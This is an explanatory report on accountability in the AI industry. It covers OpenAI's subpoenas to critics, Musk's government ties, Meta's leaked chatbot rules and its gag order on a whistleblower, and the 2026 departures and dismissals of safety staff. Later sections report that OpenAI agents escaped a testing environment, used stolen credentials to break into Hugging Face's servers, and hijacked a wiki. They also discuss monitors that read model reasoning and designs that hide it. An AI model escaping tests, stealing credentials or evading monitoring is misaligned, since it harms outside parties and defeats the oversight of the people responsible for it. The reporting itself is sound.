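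After the Bores race, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest general election bet, on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of its other money went to safe seats, where a win is weak evidence that the ads worked. Winners may still feel grateful, or fear that the money will go to an opponent next time, but spending reports don't measure either effect.

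### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI made Altman's investments public, but OpenAI also used it to seek information about its critics. In American civil cases, a party's lawyers can usually send a subpoena to an outsider without first asking a judge. The outsider can object, and the party must then ask the court to enforce the subpoena. A small organisation may therefore have to spend time and pay legal fees even when a subpoena is overbroad.

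In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode, which also received a subpoena, had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure and had worked on SB 53, California's bill on safety and transparency at frontier AI companies. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

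According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but Calvin waited until the governor had signed the bill to give his own account, on X on October 10, because he didn't want the dispute to distract from the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a "pretext" to intimidate critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them. Encode says Musk does not fund it.

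Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said that he and his organisation had also received subpoenas. By his account, OpenAI asked for every document about its governance and investors, which in practice meant a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Such a list could expose insiders who had spoken in confidence, even if OpenAI wanted it only for the Musk case.

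Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He said that Encode's support for Musk and incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions" about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also said that subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit, and published an excerpt that he said contained all the document requests.

Kwon had a reasonable case for asking who funded Encode. The group had taken a side in the lawsuit, and secret coordination with Musk, a competitor with a record of attacking OpenAI, would have been relevant. But this was a much weaker reason to demand messages about SB 53, which would have regulated OpenAI whoever won the case. OpenAI had also been lobbying to let companies satisfy the bill through federal agreements or European rules. A question about Musk's money could have been much narrower. The breadth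 of the requests supports Calvin's suspicion, though lawyers often ask for more than they need, and no public document states an intention to intimidate.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company on X the same day, writing in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up was possibly a risk to his whole career. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but said OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He revealed nothing confidential. OpenAI's old exit agreements had forbidden former staff from making this kind of public criticism.

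Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied since. By then, SB 53 had become law. If OpenAI meant to silence Encode, it failed, and the subpoenas brought the group far more attention. Other small groups may still have learned that criticising the company can be expensive, though there would be no record of this.

### Musk, the Pentagon and the labour board

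Musk has had much closer ties to the Trump administration than any other head of a frontier AI company. He reportedly spent more than $260 million to elect Trump and his allies in 2024, then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, until May 2025. His companies also do business with the government and answer to its regulators.

In July 2025, the Defense Department announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. A former Pentagon employee who had helped plan the programme told NBC News that nobody had discussed xAI with him before he left in March. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how xAI had won the contract, whether Musk had benefited improperly from his government role,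 and how the department would deal with Grok's false or offensive answers.

The announcement shows that xAI won a contract worth up to $200 million. Three competitors got contracts with the same maximum, so the amount doesn't suggest special treatment. The former employee's account is a fair reason to ask how xAI joined the list, but xAI may have become a serious candidate after he left. Answering Warren's questions would require internal records of who proposed the company and how officials assessed it.

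A dispute at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, is much better documented. In 2022, after a sexual misconduct allegation against Musk, which he denied, became public, SpaceX employees wrote an open letter asking the company to distance itself from his behaviour and enforce its harassment policies consistently. SpaceX dismissed eight people involved with the letter. In January 2024, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which protects workers who jointly raise concerns about their conditions, brought a case alleging that the dismissals were illegal.

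SpaceX argued that the case belonged with the National Mediation Board, which handles labour relations at railways and airlines. The NLRB rejected that argument in March 2024. A year later, after Trump had returned to office, SpaceX asked again, and the NLRB's acting general counsel agreed to seek the mediation board's opinion. In January 2026, the mediation board concluded that it had jurisdiction over SpaceX. The NLRB dismissed the charges in February.

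The NLRB dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and did not decide whether SpaceX had treated the workers lawfully. The mediation board reasoned that SpaceX is a "carrier by air" because its rockets pass through the air and it carries cargo and some passengers for customers. It added that SpaceX carries mail under government contracts, since its spacecraft sometimes take letters to and from the International Space Station.

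Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal called this reasoning "absurd" in an April 2026 letter to the NLRB's general counsel (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They argued that SpaceX is a manufacturer like Boeing, which remains under the NLRB, and that the agency had not explained its change of position. They also objected that the transfer ended the workers' case, because the law on railways and airlines doesn't protect the same kind of collective complaint. They asked whether any NLRB officials had communicated with Musk or his representatives about the decision.

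The case files show that SpaceX asked for the referral, that the NLRB reversed itself after a change of president, and that the company benefited, but not that Musk influenced the decision. Trump had replaced the agency's general counsel in his first days back in office, and new leaders often take a narrower view of workers' rights without any donor's request. The NLRB has also consulted the mediation board in other doubtful cases. But the agency didn't explain why it accepted an argument in 2026 that it had rejected in 2024, which makes an ordinary change of policy harder to believe. After years of publicity and a formal government case, the dismissed workers still had no ruling on whether SpaceX was allowed to fire them.

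## Meta's leaked chatbot rules and Sarah Wynn-Williams's account of China

In 2025, Reuters reported on an internal rulebook for Meta's chatbots that it had obtained. Meta confirmed the rulebook was genuine, and had deleted its worst passages before Reuters published the story. The same year, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, publicly accused the company of courting the Chinese government. Meta denies her account and was still enforcing an order against her at the end of November 2026.

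### What the chatbot rules allowed

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published a report by Jeff Horwitz on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of about 200 pages. Employees used the document when building and training the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It classified sample replies as acceptable or unacceptable.

One section of Meta's rules covered users who describe themselves as children. It allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to call the child's body "a work of art", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Elsewhere, the rules let chatbots make up information if they added a disclaimer, and let them help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people".

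In the document, Meta cautioned that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. That caveat doesn't help Meta much, because the rules set the limit of what trainers should tolerate, so a trainer who saw a flirtatious reply to a child had no reason to correct it. But the document doesn't show how often the chatbots produced such replies.

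Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters story as republished by Global News. Meta nevertheless told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Senator Ed Markey pointed out in a letter to the company that the document repeatedly gave examples involving children. The repetition makes it harder to believe that reviewers missed them, as they might miss a single line in 200 pages.

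Meta removed the passages on romance with children within two weeks of receiving questions from Reuters, but left other passages that Reuters had asked about unchanged. PC Gamer noted that Meta also did not comment on the rule about demeaning people by race. Meta declined to release the new version, so outsiders had to rely on its account of what the revised rules contained.

New rules don't change a chatbot's behaviour until staff retrain it or filter its replies. Later that August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. The suspension protected teenagers more reliably than the deletion had, because it didn't depend on a model following its training.

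### The letters and inquiries that followed

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee, opened an inquiry the day after the story appeared. He asked Meta for every draft of the rules and the names of those responsible. On August 25, 44 state attorneys general of both parties told Meta and about a dozen other AI companies in a letter, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Meta, OpenAI, Google's parent and four other companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children.

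In their letter, the attorneys general warned the companies but demanded no records and set no penalty, so no formal outcome is pending. Any of them can still sue under state law. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over children's safety on its platforms, and in March 2026 a jury awarded the state $375 million. The chatbot leak can't have prompted that suit, which began well before it, but the case shows that a state can impose a financial cost on Meta by suing.

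In September 2025, Hawley's subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries. The next month, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. By the end of 2025, Hawley had published no findings on who at Meta wrote or approved the rules.

Companies must answer the FTC's orders, but the orders do not accuse them of breaking the law. The studies based on these orders are slow. In December 2020, the agency ordered social media companies to describe their data practices, and it published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would arrive in 2029, although the FTC can open a case sooner if it finds grounds in the answers.

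### Wynn-Williams's claims about China

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked at Facebook (now Meta) from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. She filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC in April 2024 and another with the Justice Department in March 2025. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on March 11, 2025. On April 9, she testified before Hawley's subcommittee and accused Meta of working "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party, according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025).

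She made five main claims about China:

- Facebook developed censorship tools for the Chinese authorities while trying to enter the country.
- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was ready to give the party access to the data of millions of Chinese and American users in exchange for entry, as Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges in her *Complaint* against Meta.
- The company misrepresented its dealings with China to Congress.
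- From 2015, it briefed Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, and helped China compete with American companies.
- It built an $18 billion business by assisting China, the claim that Ortutay (2025) put in the headline of *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*.

The censorship claim has the most independent support. In November 2016, the New York Times reported that Facebook had built software that could keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places, to help it enter China. Facebook never launched there, so the tools are mainly evidence of what the company was prepared to do. The claim about user data is also about willingness, since it concerns Zuckerberg's "readiness" to make a trade.

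Her evidence on AI is weaker. She testified that a "straight line" led from the briefings to reports that Chinese researchers had used Llama, Meta's AI model, for military purposes. But Meta first released Llama in 2023, more than five years after she left. It let almost anyone download later versions, so Chinese researchers didn't need a briefing from 2015 to use the model. Meta may still have told officials something valuable, but showing that would require the slides, notes or recollections of people who attended.

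The $18 billion figure comes from Meta's annual report and is the revenue the company attributed to China in 2024. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so the money comes mostly from Chinese businesses that advertise to customers abroad. This revenue gives Meta a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, but it doesn't show that Meta earned the money by helping the government.

Meta called her testimony false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025). The company said that Zuckerberg had been open about his interest in China and that it does not operate its services there. In a statement carried by NZ Herald, Meta spokesman Andy Stone dismissed her book as a mix of old, previously reported claims and "false accusations about our executives". He also said Meta had fired her for poor performance, which she disputes.

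Calling a claim old does not deny it, and Stone's statement leaves unclear which of the claims about China Meta accepts. Wynn-Williams says Meta threatened her publisher with a defamation claim, and she argues that it never brought one because it knows the book is true. That doesn't follow, because Meta could have other reasons not to sue. A company as prominent as Meta would probably have to prove that she lied or was reckless about the truth, and a suit would let her lawyers demand its internal files on China.

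### Why the rulebook had a quicker effect

Readers could believe the chatbot story without trusting Reuters' source, because Reuters had the text and Meta confirmed it was authentic. Anyone could see what was wrong with it. Nobody at Meta was likely to defend the passages in public, and the company lost almost nothing by deleting them.

Wynn-Williams described meetings and decisions that were at least seven years old when she published. Meta can't undo them, and admitting them could expose it to claims that it had misled investors or Congress. To check her account, an investigator would need Meta's emails from those years and sworn testimony from the other people involved. Her documents may support parts of her account, but people who worked with her on China could explain those documents differently.

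The Senate has the power to seek that evidence. On April 10, 2025, Hawley asked Zuckerberg to testify at a second hearing and told him that the public "deserves to hear your response", according to Senator Hawley's office (2025). The request was not a subpoena. In July 2026, lawyers for two other Meta whistleblowers wrote that Zuckerberg had made it "crystal clear" he did not want to appear before the Judiciary Committee.

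### The order against Wynn-Williams

When Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams in 2017, she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the kind of term OpenAI dropped in 2024. She says she had no real choice, because Facebook would not reimburse more than $300,000 in business expenses or continue her family's health cover unless she signed. Meta says she accepted a payout of $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, wrongly dates the clause to her hiring. The date matters because Meta's case depends on her having accepted the terms in exchange for money.

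The agreement sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. Meta applied for an emergency order on March 7, 2025, four days before publication. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing. Her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) states that Meta sent notice only to an email address she hadn't used for years, then sent the resulting order to her current one.

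The March 12 order bars Wynn-Williams and her lawyers from making "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and from promoting the book. It also requires her to retract earlier such comments where she can. Fortune reported that the arbitrator had no authority over her publisher, Macmillan, which kept selling the book and pointed out that the order did not address the book's claims. The memoir became a bestseller. A 2025 release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company’s Stunning Complicity with China*, was therefore wrong to state that Meta had forced courts to order the book off the shelves.

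Meta has also overstated the ruling. ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026) quotes a Meta statement that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke Wynn-Williams's agreement. The emergency arbitrator made a temporary order based on Meta's likely success, without hearing her side. A different arbitrator has to decide the dispute itself.

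On March 31, the emergency arbitrator refused to lift the order and suggested that it barred Wynn-Williams even from informal talks with legislators. She testified to Congress nine days later. The law treats such testimony separately, but the ruling could still discourage insiders from privately telling a senator's staff what to look for.

Meta is seeking $50,000 in arbitration for each breach of the severance agreement. In March 2026, it asked for further penalties over Wynn-Williams's appearances at events where, she says, she mentioned neither Meta nor the book. The new arbitrator warned her that she breaks the order if she chooses to appear where she should know the book is on sale and her presence is likely to help sell it. So in May she sat silently on stage at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, while the other panellists talked. Meta then asked for more penalties, citing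 reports that the publicity had raised sales.

On June 25, she sued Meta in federal court in California. According to her lawyers' announcement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), she is seeking an end to the order and a ruling that the non-disparagement and arbitration clauses are unenforceable.

She argues that the order violates the First Amendment, although the amendment restrains the government and Meta is a private company enforcing a contract she signed. She reasons that the arbitration rules allow only remedies a court could grant, and that no court could ban someone from speaking before deciding whether the law protects the speech. A judge who rejected that argument would in effect let companies use arbitration to get an order they couldn't get in court.

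She also relies on a 2022 law that lets people with sexual harassment disputes refuse arbitration if they agreed to it before the dispute arose. She alleges that her supervisor harassed her. Meta says an investigation in 2017 found her allegations misleading and unfounded. Because she signed the agreement after the alleged harassment, Meta can argue that the dispute already existed and the law doesn't apply. She replies that the present dispute, over what she disclosed, began years later.

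The judge heard both sides in August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. The order was still in force on November 26, when Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London and, as Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* put it, had to "talk around" her own book. Maitlis (2026), in *Emily Maitlis's diary*, reports that Wynn-Williams told the audience she was scared and might end up "crushed and bankrupted". Meta could not have obtained such an order against the chatbot rulebook, because Reuters' source remained unnamed and nobody had to go on television to defend the document.

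### Grassley's letters and two more dismissals

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Meta on April 14, 2025, five days after Wynn-Williams testified. He asked how often employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities or Congress, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He had put similar questions to OpenAI in 2024, when his party was in the minority. By 2025, he chaired the Judiciary Committee and had a much better chance of obtaining a subpoena. In May, he wrote to Zuckerberg again, about Wynn-Williams's allegations of sexual harassment, and Meta's deputy general counsel wrote to him, repeating the company's criticism of her. On July 22, 2026, Grassley (2026) complained that Meta had still not fully answered his April 2025 questions.

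The July 2026 letter also raised a new allegation involving Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who researched how people use Meta's products. They were among six current and former employees who gave Congress documents in May 2025. The six alleged that Meta suppressed research on the dangers its virtual-reality headsets and other products pose to children. In September 2025, Meta told reporters that the examples had been "stitched together" to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including young people's safety. Two of the six testified under their own names, while DeFriez and Sevedge stayed anonymous and kept helping Senate staff, including Grassley's. Meta has since dismissed DeFriez and Sevedge.

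In the letter Grassley attached, their lawyers give reasons to suspect retaliation. After DeFriez posted the Washington Post's story about the disclosures on an internal forum, the personnel department deleted the post. Meta told him on January 13, 2026 that a reorganisation had eliminated his job, but he knew of nobody else on his team who had lost theirs. It dismissed Sevedge on May 20 without his supervisor's knowledge. The lawyers argue that Meta could have identified the men from their published declarations, from its records of who had opened which files, and from a hidden code on at least one document.

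Other details favour Meta or are ambiguous. On the day it told DeFriez, Meta began cutting more than 1,000 jobs in its virtual-reality division, so a reorganisation did take place. His manager had told him the personnel department had been monitoring him for seven months because he complained about censorship of employees' posts. If that conversation took place soon after the September story, the monitoring began before he went to Congress. During the New Mexico trial in February 2026, Meta's lawyers were still trying to get a former colleague to confirm both men's identities. They may have wanted proof of what they already suspected, or they may not have known whom the company had just dismissed.

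The lawyers also quote Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who told staff in early 2025 that people leak to pressure the company to change, but that "the opposite is more likely." Meta quickly deleted the leaked chatbot rules that August, which suggests he was wrong, at least about leaks that expose embarrassing problems that are easy to fix.

Grassley gave Meta until August 5 to respond. Meta's records could show who chose the two men for dismissal and whether those people knew about the disclosures to Congress. If Meta doesn't hand over the records, getting them would probably require a subpoena or a lawsuit by the two men.

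## Insiders who resigned or were dismissed in 2026

Several prominent employees left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and warned publicly about the companies. Most of them offered judgements rather than new facts. The public learned more from leaked emails, which showed OpenAI executives putting a release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. In the week those emails became public, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny.

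### Resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI

On February 9, Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned and posted his farewell letter on X. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. He gave no example of Anthropic setting its values aside, so readers couldn't check the complaint and the company had nothing specific to answer.

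Two days later, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a New York Times essay. She had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. OpenAI had announced in January that it would test ads, so she didn't expose a hidden plan, but she objected to a specific decision whose results readers can follow.

The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to AI risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. His estimate suggests that Coxon's fear was not a fringe view inside the company. It is much weaker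 evidence for the charge of irresponsibility, which depends on what the two companies did.

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was unusually well placed to know what the reports left out, but readers can't tell from a complaint about culture whether they left out anything important.

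Former employees must usually still keep company information confidential, even if the company has dropped its ban on criticism, as OpenAI did in 2024. They are therefore safest publishing only opinions, and take a much greater legal risk if they support those opinions with internal documents.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, by the company's own account, it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of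 tests.

On September 29, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had also emailed top executives months before the breach with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The reporters saw the messages, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the story. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees told the New York Times that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

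The executives read the warning and replied, so they didn't quite ignore it, but they decided that the schedule mattered more. OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline and published a whistleblowing policy in 2024. A reporting channel can deliver a concern and hide who raised it, but it can't make an executive delay a launch, so neither measure would have helped here, where the message had already reached people with the power to act.

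In comments that do not contradict the emails, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve faster.

Better monitoring might have stopped the breach. Constantin reported that in late October OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors and said they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easy test, because the people who built the monitors already knew what had gone wrong. Still, 30 hours is plenty of time to shut down a test, and the result supports the employees' general point. The public doesn't know what monitoring the employees asked for or whether it would have resembled the new system. *OpenAI was warned,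 months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) called for OpenAI to replace its management, but one email exchange isn't enough evidence for that conclusion.

Other insiders told the Times that the exchange was typical. Independent security researchers also said they had found flaws that exposed employees' messages, internal source code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first didn't take their reports seriously. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately. OpenAI could have acted immediately on some reports and not on others, and dated correspondence with the researchers would show how long each repair took.

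Congress had asked about the breach before the Times published the emails. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. OpenAI answered on August 31. In his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar called the response "insufficient" because the company hadn't released the logs he had asked for. He did not yet know that two employees had warned executives. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings in its answer, and members of Congress learned of them from the Times.

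### The executive who opposed adult mode

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team. She had told colleagues that she opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations, and that she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February.

OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The order of events is suspicious but doesn't settle the matter, since a person who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague. The complaint against her and the record of OpenAI's investigation would be much better evidence, but employers rarely publish such records, partly to protect the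 people who complain.

She warned internally about an unreleased product. The public learned of the warning only because she lost her job and a reporter uncovered a possible reason for her departure.

### How OpenAI looks for leakers

The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI used a custom version of ChatGPT to search for leakers. When a news story revealed internal information, security staff fed the text into the tool, which had access to company documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool then identified files or channels that contained the published information and the people who could open them.

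This narrows a search but doesn't show who talked. If 40 people could open a file, the tool produces 40 names. Safety researchers may come up often because their work requires them to read widely across the company. The tool also has no obvious way to distinguish a stolen product plan from a report of wrongdoing, since both would match internal files in the same way. It is not publicly known whether the tool has ever identified a leaker.

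In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired two safety staff members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported at the time. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In 2026, the issue was again how much staff may show to outside experts.

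### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to examine it. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had pushed to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). OpenAI therefore had a reason to suspect them when details of a design with less visible workings leaked, and they had a reason to suspect that they had lost their jobs because of their views.

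Press reports and the two sides' statements give this sequence:

- On September 1, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Its design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning steps harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.
- Later in September, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
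- By October 1, OpenAI had dismissed them, and the Journal broke the news that day. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".
- On October 8, the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, denying that they had leaked to The Information.
- On October 9, OpenAI answered that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as CBS News reported.
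- In late October, the Journal described the phone checks.
- On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman and asked for answers by November 13.

The phone checks came before the Times published the emails about monitoring, so that story can't have prompted the investigation. Nobody has publicly identified the three as the story's sources.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Constantin reports that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with him. People use this setting to hide things, but many also use it routinely for privacy. Because the messages delete themselves after a set time, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what they said.

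*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access for six days after the Hugging Face breach. Staff therefore had permission to discuss some confidential matters with some people at these organisations. That permission did not necessarily cover discussing Astra's design with Greenblatt, but it makes it harder for outsiders, and perhaps for staff too, to tell which discussions were allowed.

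### What each researcher was told

OpenAI has described the three cases together, but the researchers report different grounds for each. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR. If Korbak remembers the meeting correctly, the company's public explanation leaves out the reason it gave him.

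Wang's case involved access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Wang had received this access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to. They write that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox without any label, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. OpenAI could easily confirm or disprove this account, since emails to IT and to the executive should exist.

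Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep advanced models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

In their letter, the three wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". This is more careful than a flat denial, because someone who shared information believing his job allowed it could write the same. According to Constantin, they have also said they never gave confidential information to outsiders, which is a stronger claim. The letter doesn't mention Signal, Greenblatt or the phone checks, all of which became public two weeks later.

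The three made a better argument about the Astra article. They wrote that it had damaged Korbak and Balesni's effort to get companies to agree on limits to designs that hide a model's reasoning. A researcher might still leak in the hope that public alarm would help, but the article did not obviously serve the pair's purpose.

Whether the rules were clear is also in dispute. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent. General rules on secrecy may have been clear while the rules for working with METR changed from week to week. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the policy it says each person broke, with its date.

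Outsiders still don't know what information the three allegedly shared or whether anyone outside OpenAI misused it. Press accounts of the information differ. Free Press Journal refers to model designs, while Bloomberg, as cited by Nolan, reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The source of the Astra article is still unidentified. The researchers also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

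### The letter from House Democrats

Within days of the first report, before the researchers had said anything, Casar wrote on X, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers." The letter he led on October 29 was a little more cautious and called them "apparent whistleblowers". A lawyer whom Nolan quoted said existing law probably did not protect the sharing OpenAI alleged.

The letter contains 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

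Any company would find it hard to make such a broad promise, because almost any technical detail of an advanced model can count as safety information, including details a competitor would pay for. The narrower questions about the three dismissals are easier to answer, though OpenAI could refuse, citing the privacy of former employees.

Neither side appears to have published a reply from OpenAI since the deadline passed. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, but he and the other signatories belonged to the minority party and could not force an answer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power, and around the time of the dismissals he issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks. The FTC had also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those inquiries seem more likely to cover the two employees' emails about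 monitoring than the dispute over Signal chats.

### Secrecy and fear among the remaining staff

OpenAI has strong reasons to guard its designs. A competitor that learned how Astra works could copy it without paying for the research. Spying is also a real threat. Weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. No employer can let each researcher decide alone which outsiders may see its most valuable secrets. OpenAI wrote that its work depends on "a high degree of trust", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

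In this case, though, the suspected secret was itself a safety problem. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of deception or plans to break rules. If a new design hides the reasoning, monitoring gets harder. Outside experts have good reason to want to know this, but fully explaining why the reasoning is hidden may reveal how the design works. Staff could discuss the loss of visibility in general terms, as OpenAI's own leaders had already done in public, but an auditor would need more detail to judge how serious it is.

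Checking employees' personal phones may also expose messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a colleague with a complaint of her own. Even if security staff look at only one chat, the list of recent contacts can show them who the employee has been talking to. Employees may formally be free to refuse, but few would expect to keep their jobs if they did.

Wang warned that people still at OpenAI would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals showed the danger of letting the industry supervise itself. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he has both knowledge of the issue and an interest in it. Another incident that Nolan described gives Koch's argument some support. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site,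 and the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it.

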